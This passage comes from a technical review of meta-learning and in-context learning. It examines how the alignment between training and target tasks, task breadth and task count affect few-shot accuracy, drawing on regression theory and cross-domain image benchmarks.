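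If features matter more than the choice of tasks, the three learners should score about the same, and no better than a linear classifier on the frozen features. If matching the training tasks to the test tasks matters more, the learner trained on colour tasks should win, especially at one shot. The 2018 conjecture predicts that the learner trained on constructed tasks will beat the one trained on shape tasks. Repeating the experiment with the backbone unfrozen would show how much the tasks affect the features.

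*Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda, 2025) used the same architecture on 12 datasets and found that accuracy tended to rise with task diversity. The relationship was strongest for MAML, where diversity accounted for up to about 40% of the variation in accuracy. But the images also differed between datasets, and the study did not control how many were used for training.

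Label information is hard to hold fixed when it enters through a trained network, as it does through the borrowed classifiers that Sun and colleagues use. CAMeLU, which constructs tasks for in-context learning, has the same problem because its backbone was trained with labels.

The face experiments of Ren and colleagues partly test the conjecture, since misaligned labelled tasks improved on features learned without labels. Training the same features on tasks constructed without labels from the same photographs would test it directly.

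## Whether broad training tasks can make up for poor alignment

With images, it is hard to say how far a set of training tasks is from the target. Linear regression is easier to study because a researcher can set the mismatch exactly and, in simple cases, calculate the error it causes. A task is a list of d weights, w, and each input x is a list of d numbers. The correct output is the weighted sum

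y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d,

usually with some random noise added. The model receives several input–output pairs from one task, then a new input, and predicts its output. Garg and colleagues trained their transformer on problems of this kind.

The red-circle task also fits this form. Let x₁ be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, let x₂ be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let a positive output mean label A. With weights (1, 0), the label depends only on shape, and with (0, 1), only on colour. With weights such as (0.7, 0.7), it depends on both.

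### Measuring alignment with covariances

Suppose the weights average zero across the training tasks. Their *covariance matrix*, C_train, then records how much they vary in each direction, and C_test does the same for the target tasks. A simple measure of misalignment is

tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d,

where tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the weights vary independently, this is the target variance divided by the training variance, averaged over the directions. A high score means that the target tasks depend on weights that hardly varied in training.

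For example, suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.8 for shape and 0.2 for colour, and the target tasks have a total variance of 2. If the targets depend only on shape, the score is (2/1.8)/2, or 0.56. If they depend only on colour, it is (2/0.2)/2, or 5. Training with a variance of 1 for both shape and colour gives a score of 1 in either case.

This measure leaves out the number of training tasks and the number of examples in each. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive one that includes them. They analyse a simplified transformer that trains on k different tasks, and find that in high dimensions its error on the target tasks is the sum of two parts:

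error ≈ e_scalar + e_misalign, where e_misalign = tr(C_test K)/d.

The first part, e_scalar, depends on the total variance of the target weights but not on their directions. The second part has the same form as the simple measure, with a matrix K in place of C_train⁻¹. Like C_train⁻¹, K is large in directions where the training weights varied little. But K also depends on how well the model can learn C_train from k tasks and how noisy its examples are.

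With unlimited training data, both parts have a simple meaning. If a direction has training variance c and target variance t, and the examples reveal each weight with noise of variance σ, then e_misalign is the average over directions of

t·(σ/(c + σ))².

This is the error from shrinking the weights too much, as in the earlier one-observation example. The other part, e_scalar, comes from noise the learner lets through and noise in the output itself.

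The table gives the total error over both weights for the two directions, calculated from these formulas with σ = 1 and no output noise.

| Target variances (shape, colour) | Simple measure, training (1.8, 0.2) | Error, training (1.8, 0.2) | Error, training (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| (1.8, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 2.78 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| (0, 2) | 5.00 | 1.83 | 1.00 |

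Training with equal variances gives the same error on every target with this total variance, and it gives the lowest worst-case error, much as uniform search gave the lowest worst-case regret. The narrower training is better if shape accounts for more than about 73% of the target variance. So if a designer expects 90%, the true share can be up to about 17 percentage points lower before broad training becomes better. Under the simple measure, the break-even point is 90%, because that measure always equals 1 when training and target match and so doesn't reflect the benefit of matching.

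The choice of training tasks matters less when the learner has more examples. With 20 noisy readings of each weight instead of one, the narrow learner's disadvantage on pure colour targets falls from 0.83 to 0.06.

Letey and colleagues also tested their measure on an ordinary two-layer transformer, which their theory does not cover. They kept the training covariance fixed, varied the target covariance, and compared the order of the errors with the order each measure predicted. The rank correlation was 0.99 for e_misalign, 0.96 for the simple measure, and only 0.39 for a measure based on *centred kernel alignment*, a common score for how similar two sets of representations are. This is probably because the centred kernel alignment score is highest when the two covariances are identical, whereas the error can be even lower when the targets are concentrated in the strongest training direction,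 as in the first row of the table.

The correlation of 0.99 shows that the measure can rank targets for a given set of training tasks. A designer usually has to choose training tasks for a given target instead, and this test did not cover that case because it did not vary the training covariance.

### When more tasks, or matching tasks, do not help

Adding training tasks reduces the error if the tasks are well aligned with the target, but Letey and colleagues found that the error can rise steadily with the number of tasks if alignment is poor.

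The two-part error suggests why. Suppose the training variances are 1.98 for shape and 0.02 for colour, and the target depends only on colour. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 2.00, but the trained learner's error is 2.36 because it picks up noise from the shape weight and ignores almost everything the examples reveal about colour. A model that has seen only a few tasks in a high-dimensional space uses only a few directions. With more tasks, it learns to use more of the directions that were strong in training. Each of these adds noise, with little benefit if the target depends on a weak direction.

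Training on the target distribution is not always best either. Letey and colleagues considered targets with 100 directions, a few strong and most weak. When there were few training tasks, the error was lower if training concentrated on the strong directions even more than the target did. Too much concentration raised the error again, and the advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that no prior does better than the true one, because a model that has seen only a few tasks from the target distribution hasn't learned the true prior. Such a model can do better by learning the most important directions well than by learning all of them badly. The result doesn't support using broad constructed tasks, since the mismatch that helped made training narrower.

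Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study breadth in another form, by changing how often extreme tasks occur while the variance stays the same. Their bound on how far the learner's beliefs are from the true task after T examples is proportional to

log(1/π(w))/T,

plus smaller terms, where π(w) is the density of the training distribution at the true weights.

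For a single weight w, we can compare a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, both with variance 1. At w = 1, log(1/π) is 1.4 for the normal distribution and 1.8 for the heavy-tailed one. At w = 5, the values are 13.4 and 7.0. Heavy tails therefore increase log(1/π) a little for typical tasks and reduce it a lot for extreme ones.

Azizian and Hasan's experiments with transformers are consistent with this. Normally distributed training weights gave the lowest error when the target tasks were close to the centre of the training distribution, and heavy-tailed weights did better when the targets were further away. The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when there were few training tasks. Their theory also predicts this, because a model needs more samples to learn a distribution with rare extremes.

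### Training on part of a sphere

The covariance formulas do not fully describe an ordinary transformer, which can learn more complicated rules than shrinking each direction by a fixed amount. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines what such a transformer does when its training tasks leave out part of the space completely.

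Each task was a ten-dimensional weight vector of length 1, so the tasks lay on the surface of a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around a fixed pole. A cap with a half-angle of 15° contains only vectors within 15° of the pole, and one with a half-angle of 180° is the whole sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers, one for each half-angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They gave each transformer 50 examples per task and measured its error on tasks at different distances from the pole.

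When the cap's half-angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost directly opposite the pole. The threshold was about 135° with noisy outputs, and the same in a classification version of the problem. Neither the number of dimensions nor the number of layers clearly changed the threshold.

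In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° contains 94% of all tasks and one of 135° contains more than 99%. The few tasks left out are very different from the training tasks. In three dimensions, a cap of 120° contains only 75% of the sphere, but Goddard and colleagues found the change at about the same angle. The spread of the tasks therefore seems to matter more than the share of the space they cover.

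Narrow training also had an advantage when examples were few. Transformers trained on caps with half-angles up to about 90° then had lower error than ordinary least squares on tasks from their own caps. Least squares uses no prior information about the weights, so it needs ten noiseless examples to find ten weights. Training on a narrow cap gives a transformer a rough estimate of the weights before it gets any examples. With many examples, though, the transformer trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even on tasks from that cap.

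### Why an ideal Bayesian learner stays in the cap

The transformers trained on wide caps generalised to weight vectors outside the cap, which an ideal Bayesian learner with a uniform prior on the cap could not do. That prior gives every vector outside the cap zero probability, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however well the vector fits the examples. The learner can only average vectors inside the cap, and with many examples it converges to the one closest to the true vector.

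For a 120° cap and a target directly opposite the pole, the closest vector in the cap is 60° from the truth. If each input has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 2 − 2cos 60° = 1. Always predicting zero gives the same error, so neither 50 examples nor 5,000 would help this learner. The transformer's error on such targets was close to zero.

The transformer therefore generalised because it had not learned the ideal solution to its training problem. Above the threshold it behaved much like least squares, which works for any weights. A plausible explanation is that knowing the boundary of a very wide cap hardly improves predictions inside it, so training does little to teach the network where the boundary is. On a narrow cap, knowing the boundary improves predictions much more, and the network comes to depend on it. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would produce this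 behaviour.

Trained networks can sometimes learn a rule that never occurred in training, if the training tasks are spread widely enough around it. This slightly weakens the argument for matching training tasks to test tasks.

Broad training tasks seem unable to make up for poor alignment when training has left out a direction entirely. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained on tasks from two separate subspaces, for example one in which only shape weights vary and one in which only colour weights vary. They prove that, with enough examples, a simplified transformer can learn any combination of the two, even though the combinations had zero probability in training. If the target tasks are tilted out of the combined space by an angle θ, an additional error proportional to sin²θ remains, however many examples there are. This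 error is a quarter of its maximum at 30° and peaks at 90°. Experiments with a GPT-2-type transformer showed the same pattern.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that models appear to generalise beyond their training tasks when the target is a combination of directions that were in those tasks. This probably helps explain the results on the sphere, but it does not explain the threshold. Even a 15° cap includes vectors that tilt slightly in every direction, so combinations of them cover the whole space, yet the transformer trained on that cap failed on tasks outside it.

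### The number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varies only the number of training tasks, whereas the caps vary how different the tasks are. It trains a transformer only on a fixed set of eight-dimensional weight vectors drawn from a normal distribution, then tests it on new vectors from the same distribution. The training tasks are therefore perfectly aligned with the target, and any failure comes from having too few of them.

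They compared the transformer with two ideal learners. One has memorised the training tasks. It gives each stored weight vector a share proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples)/2σ²),

where σ² is the noise variance, and averages the vectors with these shares. The other is *ridge regression*, a form of least squares that shrinks the weights towards zero. It is optimal for new tasks from the normal distribution.

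With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the learner that has memorised them. It did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. With 2¹⁴ tasks (about 16,000) or fewer, more training examples from the same tasks moved the transformer away from ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks (about 33,000) or more, they moved it closer, even though memorising every task would have given a lower training error.

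More data can make a meta-learner worse at new tasks if the data come from the same small set of tasks. This is a form of meta-overfitting, and it can happen even with perfect alignment.

The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in eight dimensions to 2¹⁶ in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space evenly grows faster, exponentially with the number of dimensions. The threshold also depends on the network and its training. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. A stronger penalty on large network weights lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

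These numbers do not translate directly to image benchmarks. The millions of possible tasks from miniImageNet far exceed any of these thresholds, but they all reuse the same 64 training categories, whereas the weight vectors in the regression experiment were independent of each other. A program that constructs tasks has the same problem if it only recombines the clusters of a single partition.

Goddard and colleagues combined both kinds of diversity by training 480 transformers with different caps and between 4 and 2,048 tasks. They found three outcomes:

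- With few tasks, the transformer did badly on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, it did well on new tasks inside the cap only.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, it did well everywhere.

The boundaries between these outcomes were partly diagonal, so the number of tasks needed depended on how wide the cap was. Transformers trained on few tasks from a wide cap did poorly even on tasks inside it, perhaps because the training tasks were too far apart. Spreading a fixed number of tasks as widely as possible can therefore hurt performance. This limits labelled tasks more than constructed ones, because a program can easily generate more constructed tasks.

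### Randomly transformed images

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tried an extreme form of breadth with images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels of every image by one random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. The matrix mixes all the pixels, so the images look like noise to a person, but two similar digits usually remain similar. These are still labelled tasks, because the original labels come from people.

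The number of tasks again determined what the transformer learned. With few tasks, it memorised them and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task they came from, but this did not help on new tasks. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and a large enough network, it learned new tasks from their examples, including tasks made from other datasets.

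The table shows accuracy after 99 examples for this transformer, MAML, and a network that learns by gradient descent without meta-training. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Test data | Transformer | MAML | Gradient descent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 53.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 62.2% | 48.4% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 36.3% | 37.9% |
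| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | 19.4% | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.6% | 11.3% | 10.2% |

The transformer did as well on clothing as one trained on transformed clothing images, even though its meta-training included no clothing. In this case, broad tasks fully made up for the mismatch. On photographs, the transformer was only a few points better than a network with no prior training. The random matrices had removed everything specific to images, such as which pixels are next to each other, so the transformer learned a general way to compare examples but nothing about how images work. This is enough for small, centred drawings but not for photographs.

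Better features made up much of the shortfall in accuracy. When Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through a network trained on ImageNet before applying the random transformations to its features, accuracy on the photographs rose to about 45%. This supports the features position, since meta-training still used only handwritten digits and the tasks were as unrelated to photographs as before. But it also shows how pretrained features and broad tasks can be combined, with the network providing knowledge about images and the tasks teaching the learner how to use its examples.

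Too much breadth can also prevent learning. With very many tasks, the error stayed almost constant for tens of thousands of training steps before it suddenly fell, and some transformers were still on this plateau when training ended. Larger batches of tasks shortened the plateau. Using the same label order in part of each batch removed it, perhaps because this gave the network something easy to learn first. The transformer still learned new tasks, so making the training tasks a little less varied did not make it less general.

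### Functions of a different kind

In the regression experiments so far, training and target tasks differed only in their weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, changed the kind of function instead. They trained one transformer on linear functions, one on quadratic functions (which square each input before weighting it), and one on small neural networks. They tested each one on the kinds of function it had not trained on.

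Each transformer treated the new functions as if they were of the kind it was trained on. For example, the one trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic functions as a linear model fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. With 20-dimensional inputs, its error also peaked at 20 examples, which is typical of linear regression when the number of examples equals the number of weights.

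More examples cannot correct this kind of error. Suppose the true function is y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly around zero. Any sloped line through the origin is too low on one side, so the best line through the origin is flat. Even with a million examples, a linear learner still predicts zero everywhere. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of different training tasks without adding a new kind of function, the transformer still failed on other kinds.

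The result is compatible with those of Goddard and colleagues, whose target tasks were all linear. Spreading the training weights more widely taught the transformer a method that works for all linear functions, but quadratic functions need a different method.

Training on a mixture of functions did help. Wang and colleagues trained a fourth transformer on all three kinds of function and tested it on four new ones, such as cubic functions and square roots. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three specialised transformers. A designer who does not know which kind of function to expect can therefore train on several, and would have lost little by doing so in these tests. However, the best specialist in all four tests was the one trained on small neural networks, which can approximate many other functions. Training on this kind alone would have worked about as well as training on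 the mixture.

Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model from 2024. In one experiment, each sentence could be classified by sentiment, type or location, and the labels were meaningless strings. The model used the right criterion more often as it saw more examples. This is the red-circle problem with three possible rules, all of which the model probably knew from its training. In another experiment, a random linear function of the model's internal word representations determined which of ten labels was correct, and the model's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected by chance. Llama-2-7B, an earlier model, gave similar results. The task was learnable, because a much smaller transformer learned it after training on similar tasks. These results do not show how well current language models would do.

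### From linear tasks to real ones

*The Illusion of Replacement*, a 2026 review, points out that evidence on how the training distribution affects in-context learning comes from narrower settings than in-context learning in general. Most of the experiments in this section change only the weights, so they do not test a shift in the inputs. Goddard and colleagues did restrict the inputs to a cap in one additional experiment. The transformer again began to generalise once the cap was wide enough, but the change was much less clear.

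Similarity between tasks is also harder to define outside linear regression. In linear regression, the angle between two weight vectors is a natural measure, but nobody knows an equivalent for tasks such as recognising dogs and recognising tumours. Raventós and colleagues similarly note that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks and count them.

A more important difference is the number of examples. Goddard and colleagues gave their transformers 50 examples to find ten weights, and Raventós and colleagues gave theirs up to 16 to find eight. With that many examples, a general method such as least squares or ridge regression works well for almost any weights, and a transformer that has learned it gains little from a prior over tasks. A 5-way 1-shot image task has only five examples, and a backbone may represent each image with hundreds of numbers. Many rules then fit the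 examples equally well, and no general method can choose between them without a prior. The success of wide caps is therefore better evidence about tasks with many examples than about those with one or two per class. Hsu and colleagues expected constructed tasks to have the largest advantage when examples are few, but the sphere experiments do not support this, because narrow training was at its best when examples were few.

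Constructed tasks are also not necessarily broad in the sense of these experiments. A researcher who chooses the weights can easily give them equal variance in every direction, but a program that builds tasks by clustering images can only vary the features its embedding has kept. If the target task depends on colour, tasks built from an embedding without colour would be as badly aligned as labelled tasks about shape.

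## Image benchmarks far from the training classes

Researchers test for misalignment in images by training a learner on everyday photographs, usually from ImageNet or miniImageNet, and testing it on images of other subjects. They usually call this *cross-domain few-shot learning*.

### What changes between training and testing

| Test dataset | What the learner must distinguish | Main change from everyday photographs |
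|---|---|---|
| CUB | Species of bird | Finer distinctions |
| Aircraft | Models of aircraft | Finer distinctions |
| Meta-iNat | Species of plants and animals | Finer distinctions |
| CropDiseases | Diseases on leaves | Marks on a leaf matter, not the kind of object |
| EuroSAT | Land use, such as river or highway | View from above |
| ISIC | Kinds of skin lesion | Close-up medical images |
| ChestX | Lung diseases | Grey X-ray images |

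Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019) assembled the last four datasets into a benchmark in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*. They rank the datasets by whether the images have perspective, show natural scenes and contain colour. Leaf photographs have all three properties, satellite images lack perspective, skin images lack perspective and natural scenes, and X-rays lack all three.

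This ranking mostly describes the input shift, but the distinctions the learner must make also change. *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020) points out that none of the four datasets involves objects, while miniImageNet tasks all involve recognising them. A low score on X-rays could therefore come from the change in inputs, the change in distinctions, or the difficulty of reading X-rays. Birds and aircraft come closer to isolating the change in distinctions, because the images are still ordinary photographs.

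### How labelled meta-learners fared

Guo and colleagues meta-trained five methods on labelled miniImageNet tasks, all with the same 10-layer backbone. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the same categories. They tested it with fixed features and a linear classifier, as Tian and colleagues did, and also *fine-tuned* it, meaning they continued to train the whole network on the support set. They also tried a backbone with random weights. The table shows some results on 5-way 5-shot tasks, where chance accuracy is 20%.

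| Method | CropDiseases | EuroSAT | ISIC | ChestX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 79.7% | 73.3% | 39.6% | 24.1% |
| MAML | 78.1% | 71.7% | 40.1% | 23.5% |
| Matching networks | 66.4% | 64.5% | 36.7% | 22.4% |
| Random features | 69.7% | 58.0% | 37.9% | 21.8% |
| Fixed features | 87.5% | 75.7% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned network | 89.3% | 79.1% | 48.1% | 26.0% |

They also tested with 20 and 50 examples per class, and report that meta-learning trailed simple fine-tuning by 12.8 points on average. That figure makes meta-learning look somewhat worse than it was. Prototypical networks, the best of the five methods, averaged 59.8% over all datasets and shots, 7.4 points behind the fine-tuned network. MAML's reported average of 38.8% counts four 50-shot settings as zero because the method ran out of memory. Over the eight settings MAML completed, it and prototypical networks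 both averaged 58.1%.

Matching networks averaged 50.2% accuracy, against 54.0% for features from a network with random weights, but the whole difference comes from the 50-shot tests. With 5 and 20 examples, the two tie at 51.6%, which is still a very poor result for a network trained on 64 categories. On satellite images, the accuracy of matching networks fell from 77.1% with 20 examples to 54.4% with 50, which suggests a fault in how the method handles large support sets.

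Fixed features beat prototypical networks in all 12 settings. The linear classifier could explain some of that lead, since prototypical networks only average the support points. In a later study, *How Well Do Self-Supervised Methods Perform in Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning?*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) made a closer comparison possible by applying a nearest-mean rule to the features of an ordinary classifier with the same kind of backbone and the same training categories. At five shots, this method still beat the prototypical networks of Guo and colleagues by 1.8 to 4.4 points. Training on small labelled tasks therefore seems to have produced features less useful for distant targets than training on the same labels pooled into one problem.

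More examples did not help the meta-learners catch up. Prototypical networks were 6.4 points behind the fine-tuned network with five examples per class and 9.5 points behind with 50. This suggests that the frozen features lacked some of the information the tasks required, which averaging more points in the same feature space can't add. If a poor prior were the only problem, the gap should have narrowed with more examples. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their ordinary classifier, its first layer changed the most, so even the simplest visual features needed adjusting.

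This experiment is strong evidence against relying on mismatched labelled tasks. Guo and colleagues did not test tasks constructed without labels, so the experiment is not evidence for using those instead.

### The same photographs without their labels

*Self-supervised learning* trains a network on unlabelled images, towards a goal computed from the images alone. A common goal is to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar features, and different photographs different features. UMTRA's tasks train a network to do much the same thing.

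Zhang and colleagues trained a 10-layer backbone on miniImageNet twice, once with labels and once with a self-supervised method. They froze both networks and fitted the same kind of linear classifier to each support set. On new miniImageNet categories, the labelled network scored 74.2% at five shots and the self-supervised network scored 59.5%. On all four distant datasets, the self-supervised network did better, by 0.6 points (skin lesions) to 2.7 points (crops). The lead on skin lesions is within the margin of error, but at 50 shots the self-supervised network led by at least 1.6 points on all four.

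Their explanation is that labelled training teaches a network to represent all images of a category similarly, which discards differences within the category. A network trained on shape labels doesn't need colour, so it may lose colour information that a later task depends on. Self-supervised training requires the network to distinguish individual photographs, so it keeps more of these differences.

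The advantage was less consistent with larger networks. Zhang and colleagues also compared 50-layer backbones trained on all of ImageNet. With logistic regression on top, a backbone trained with the self-supervised method SimSiam beat the one trained with labels on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 3.4 points, but with a support vector machine, the one trained with labels won on three of the four.

Accuracy on new categories from the source dataset also poorly predicted accuracy on other datasets, so a designer whose labelled data does not match the target tasks cannot rely on it to choose between saved networks.

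### Constructed tasks against labelled tasks

*Unsupervised Meta-Learning via Few-shot Pseudo-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Jang, Lee and Shin, 2023) introduces PsCo, which builds its training tasks without labels. Like UMTRA, PsCo treats each image in a batch as its own class. But it searches other recently processed images for the support examples, so a class contains several different photographs.

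Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the features of batch image i and stored image j, and let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if image j joins class i and 0 otherwise. PsCo looks for the assignment that makes

Σ Aᵢⱼsᵢⱼ

as large as possible, with K stored images in each class and no stored image in two classes. An exact solution would take too long at every training step, so the program uses a fast approximation. The features come from a slowly updated copy of the network in training. As the network improves, the classes become more accurate, whereas CACTUs fixes its clusters before meta-training starts.

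Jang and colleagues trained a five-layer network on miniImageNet and tested it on other datasets, including birds, makes of car, kinds of place and species of plant (the Plantae dataset). The table compares PsCo on 5-way tasks with the better of two meta-learners trained with labels, MAML and prototypical networks.

| Target | PsCo, 5 shots | Labelled, 5 shots | PsCo, 20 shots | Labelled, 20 shots |
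|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 57.4% | 56.7% | 68.6% | 65.0% |
| Cars | 44.0% | 41.2% | 57.5% | 48.8% |
| Places | 63.6% | 60.1% | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Plants | 52.7% | 47.3% | 64.5% | 54.9% |

On crop diseases, PsCo reached 88% at five shots and MAML reached 77%. On new miniImageNet categories, PsCo was only about one point ahead of the labelled learners at five shots and level with them at one shot. This roughly fits the 2018 conjecture, since constructed tasks had the largest advantage where the labelled tasks were misaligned.

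The comparison may favour PsCo because it trained its last layers for 50 steps on each target task's support set, which an ordinary prototypical network does not do. The labelled baselines may also have been weak. The prototypical network in the miniImageNet comparison scored 62.3% at five shots, while Cao and colleagues reached 67.2% with a smaller backbone. If the networks in the cross-domain tests were similarly weak, better training could remove PsCo's lead on birds and perhaps on cars and places.

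PsCo's lead was larger at 20 shots than at five on all four datasets, the opposite of what Hsu and colleagues had supposed. The 50 adaptation steps may partly explain this, because a larger support set provides more examples to adapt to.

The result also depended on where the labels came from. Jang and colleagues repeated the test with 50-layer backbones trained on all of ImageNet, comparing PsCo with an ordinary classifier trained on labels. The classifier scored 89.1% on birds, against 82.1% for the best version of PsCo, and 75.2% on cars, against 56.2%. On the other six datasets, the two methods were within two points. ImageNet has many categories of bird and vehicle, so training on its labels teaches some of the distinctions needed for these targets. Training on miniImageNet's labels teaches far fewer of them, because its 64 training categories are mostly unrelated. A target that is misaligned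 with one labelled dataset can therefore be fairly well aligned with another.

*Revisiting Unsupervised Meta-Learning via the Characteristics of Few-Shot Tasks* (Ye, Han and Zhan, 2020) also reports that constructed tasks can match or beat labelled ones, including across domains. The method builds its tasks from altered copies of single images. It draws many tasks from each batch, which makes training steadier with little extra computation, and changes how the learner measures similarity. With a four-layer backbone, these two changes raised 5-way 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 57.9% to 64.1%. Some of the gap between older constructed-task methods and labelled ones therefore came from how the learner was trained rather than from the tasks.

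One of their additions addresses the mismatch between constructed and real tasks. Ye and colleagues use a small transformer to adjust the features to each task during meta-training, then discard it before testing. They found that keeping it lowered accuracy, because it had specialised in telling altered copies apart. The method therefore uses the constructed tasks only to train the features, not to teach the learner how to adapt to a new task.

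### Unlabelled images from the target

A designer without labels for the target may still have images from it, such as a hospital's archive of scans. *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared labelled training on ImageNet with self-supervised training on a fifth of the target dataset's images, without their labels. This gives the self-supervised network information about the target, so the comparison is not evaluation-agnostic.

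All figures are for 5-way 5-shot tasks. Both networks had 18 layers, and a linear classifier on frozen features classified the images in each test task. The network in the last column was trained on labelled ImageNet, then on a mixture of that data and unlabelled target images. The self-supervised method is SimCLR in the third column and BYOL in the last.

| Target | Labelled ImageNet | Unlabelled target images | Labels first, then both |
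|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 92.8% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Satellite images | 84.7% | 94.1% | 90.9% |
| Skin lesions | 44.1% | 47.9% | 50.7% |
| X-rays | 25.5% | 25.3% | 30.2% |
| Places | 79.2% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| Plants | 63.2% | 60.1% | 74.2% |
| Cars | 66.4% | 44.6% | 68.9% |
| Birds | 83.9% | 47.4% | 84.3% |

On crops, training on about 8,000 unlabelled leaf photographs gave higher accuracy than training on 1.2 million labelled photographs of other things. The difference was even larger with one example per class, at 91.0% for the leaf photographs and 74.2% for the labelled ones. On birds and cars, training on labelled ImageNet photographs gave far higher accuracy than training on unlabelled photographs of birds or cars.

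Oh and colleagues explain the pattern with two measures. *Domain similarity* compares the average features of the source classes with those of the target classes. *Few-shot difficulty* is high if a network does poorly on the target even after training on labelled images from it. Self-supervised training tends to do better when similarity is low or the tasks are easy. Labels from the source help more when similarity is high and the tasks are hard. X-rays have the highest few-shot difficulty of the eight datasets, so mismatch is not the only reason for their low scores.

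The explanation fits the results but is hard to use in advance, because measuring few-shot difficulty requires labelled images from the target, and a designer who had those could train on them directly.

The labels' advantage also varied with the source dataset. On birds, self-supervised training produced more than three times as many errors as labelled ImageNet training, but only about a quarter more than labelled miniImageNet training. The two comparisons also differ in backbone and number of labelled images, so better alignment explains only part of the difference. Using both sources (last column) was the safest choice because it matched or beat labelled ImageNet training on every target, though unlabelled images alone were still better for crops and satellite images.

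### CAMeLU and its labelled counterpart

The comparison that comes closest to changing only the tasks is in Vettoruzzo, Vanschoren and colleagues (2024), *Unsupervised Meta-Learning via In-Context Learning*. Their method, CAMeLU, trains a transformer for in-context learning and builds each training task from unlabelled images as follows:

1. The program draws N images at random and treats each one as a class.
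2. It makes K altered copies of each image for the support set. Each copy goes through three changes from a list that includes cropping, rotating, shearing, blurring, shifting the colours and removing them.
3. For each query, it picks one of the N images, alters it again to get x̃, and draws another image z at random from the whole collection. The query is a blend of the two, pixel by pixel:

   x = λz + (1 − λ)x̃

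   where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The query keeps the label of x̃, which always supplies at least half of the blend.

Suppose one of the N images is a dog, z is a car and λ is 0.3. The query is a dog with a faint car over it, and the correct answer is the dog's class. Blending makes queries differ more from the support images than plain altered copies do. Pasting a rectangular piece of z into the query worked less well than blending, perhaps because the learner could then ignore part of the image.

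A frozen 50-layer backbone turns every image into 2,048 numbers. The program appends 256 numbers that represent the image's label, or a learned "unknown" marker if the image is the query. An eight-layer transformer then predicts the query's label.

The labelled counterpart, CAML, from *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (2023), trains the same kind of transformer on tasks with human-labelled categories. Vettoruzzo and colleagues trained both on ImageNet after removing the 36 categories that miniImageNet uses for validation and testing. The table shows accuracy on 5-way tasks. CIFAR-fs contains small pictures of everyday objects.

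| Target | CAMeLU, 1 shot | CAML, 1 shot | CAMeLU, 5 shots | CAML, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 76.5% | 81.8% | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-fs | 61.8% | 59.4% | 80.4% | 75.3% |
| CUB birds | 65.5% | 54.6% | 80.4% | 66.8% |
| Aircraft | 33.2% | 28.9% | 39.1% | 32.1% |
| Meta-iNat | 57.3% | 50.9% | 75.5% | 67.1% |

Constructed tasks gave better results than labelled tasks on every target except miniImageNet, which the labelled tasks matched best. The constructed tasks' lead on the other four targets was again larger with more examples. Neither learner changes its weights at meta-testing, so adaptation cannot explain the larger lead here.

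The likely cause is that the labelled training tasks required only coarse distinctions. Five random ImageNet categories might be a dog, a bridge, a violin, a mushroom and a bus, which coarse features can separate. Vinyals and colleagues suspected the same problem when their labelled tasks did not help with distinguishing dog breeds. CAMeLU's tasks require the transformer to match each query to one particular photograph, and blending makes this harder.

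Blending accounts for less than a third of CAMeLU's lead over CAML on birds. With altered copies alone, CAMeLU scored 62.2% at one shot, 7.6 points above CAML, and blending added another 3.3 points. But blending lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on miniImageNet and 2.5 on CIFAR-fs, so making the tasks harder helped with fine distinctions and slightly hurt with coarse ones.

### What the shared backbone hides

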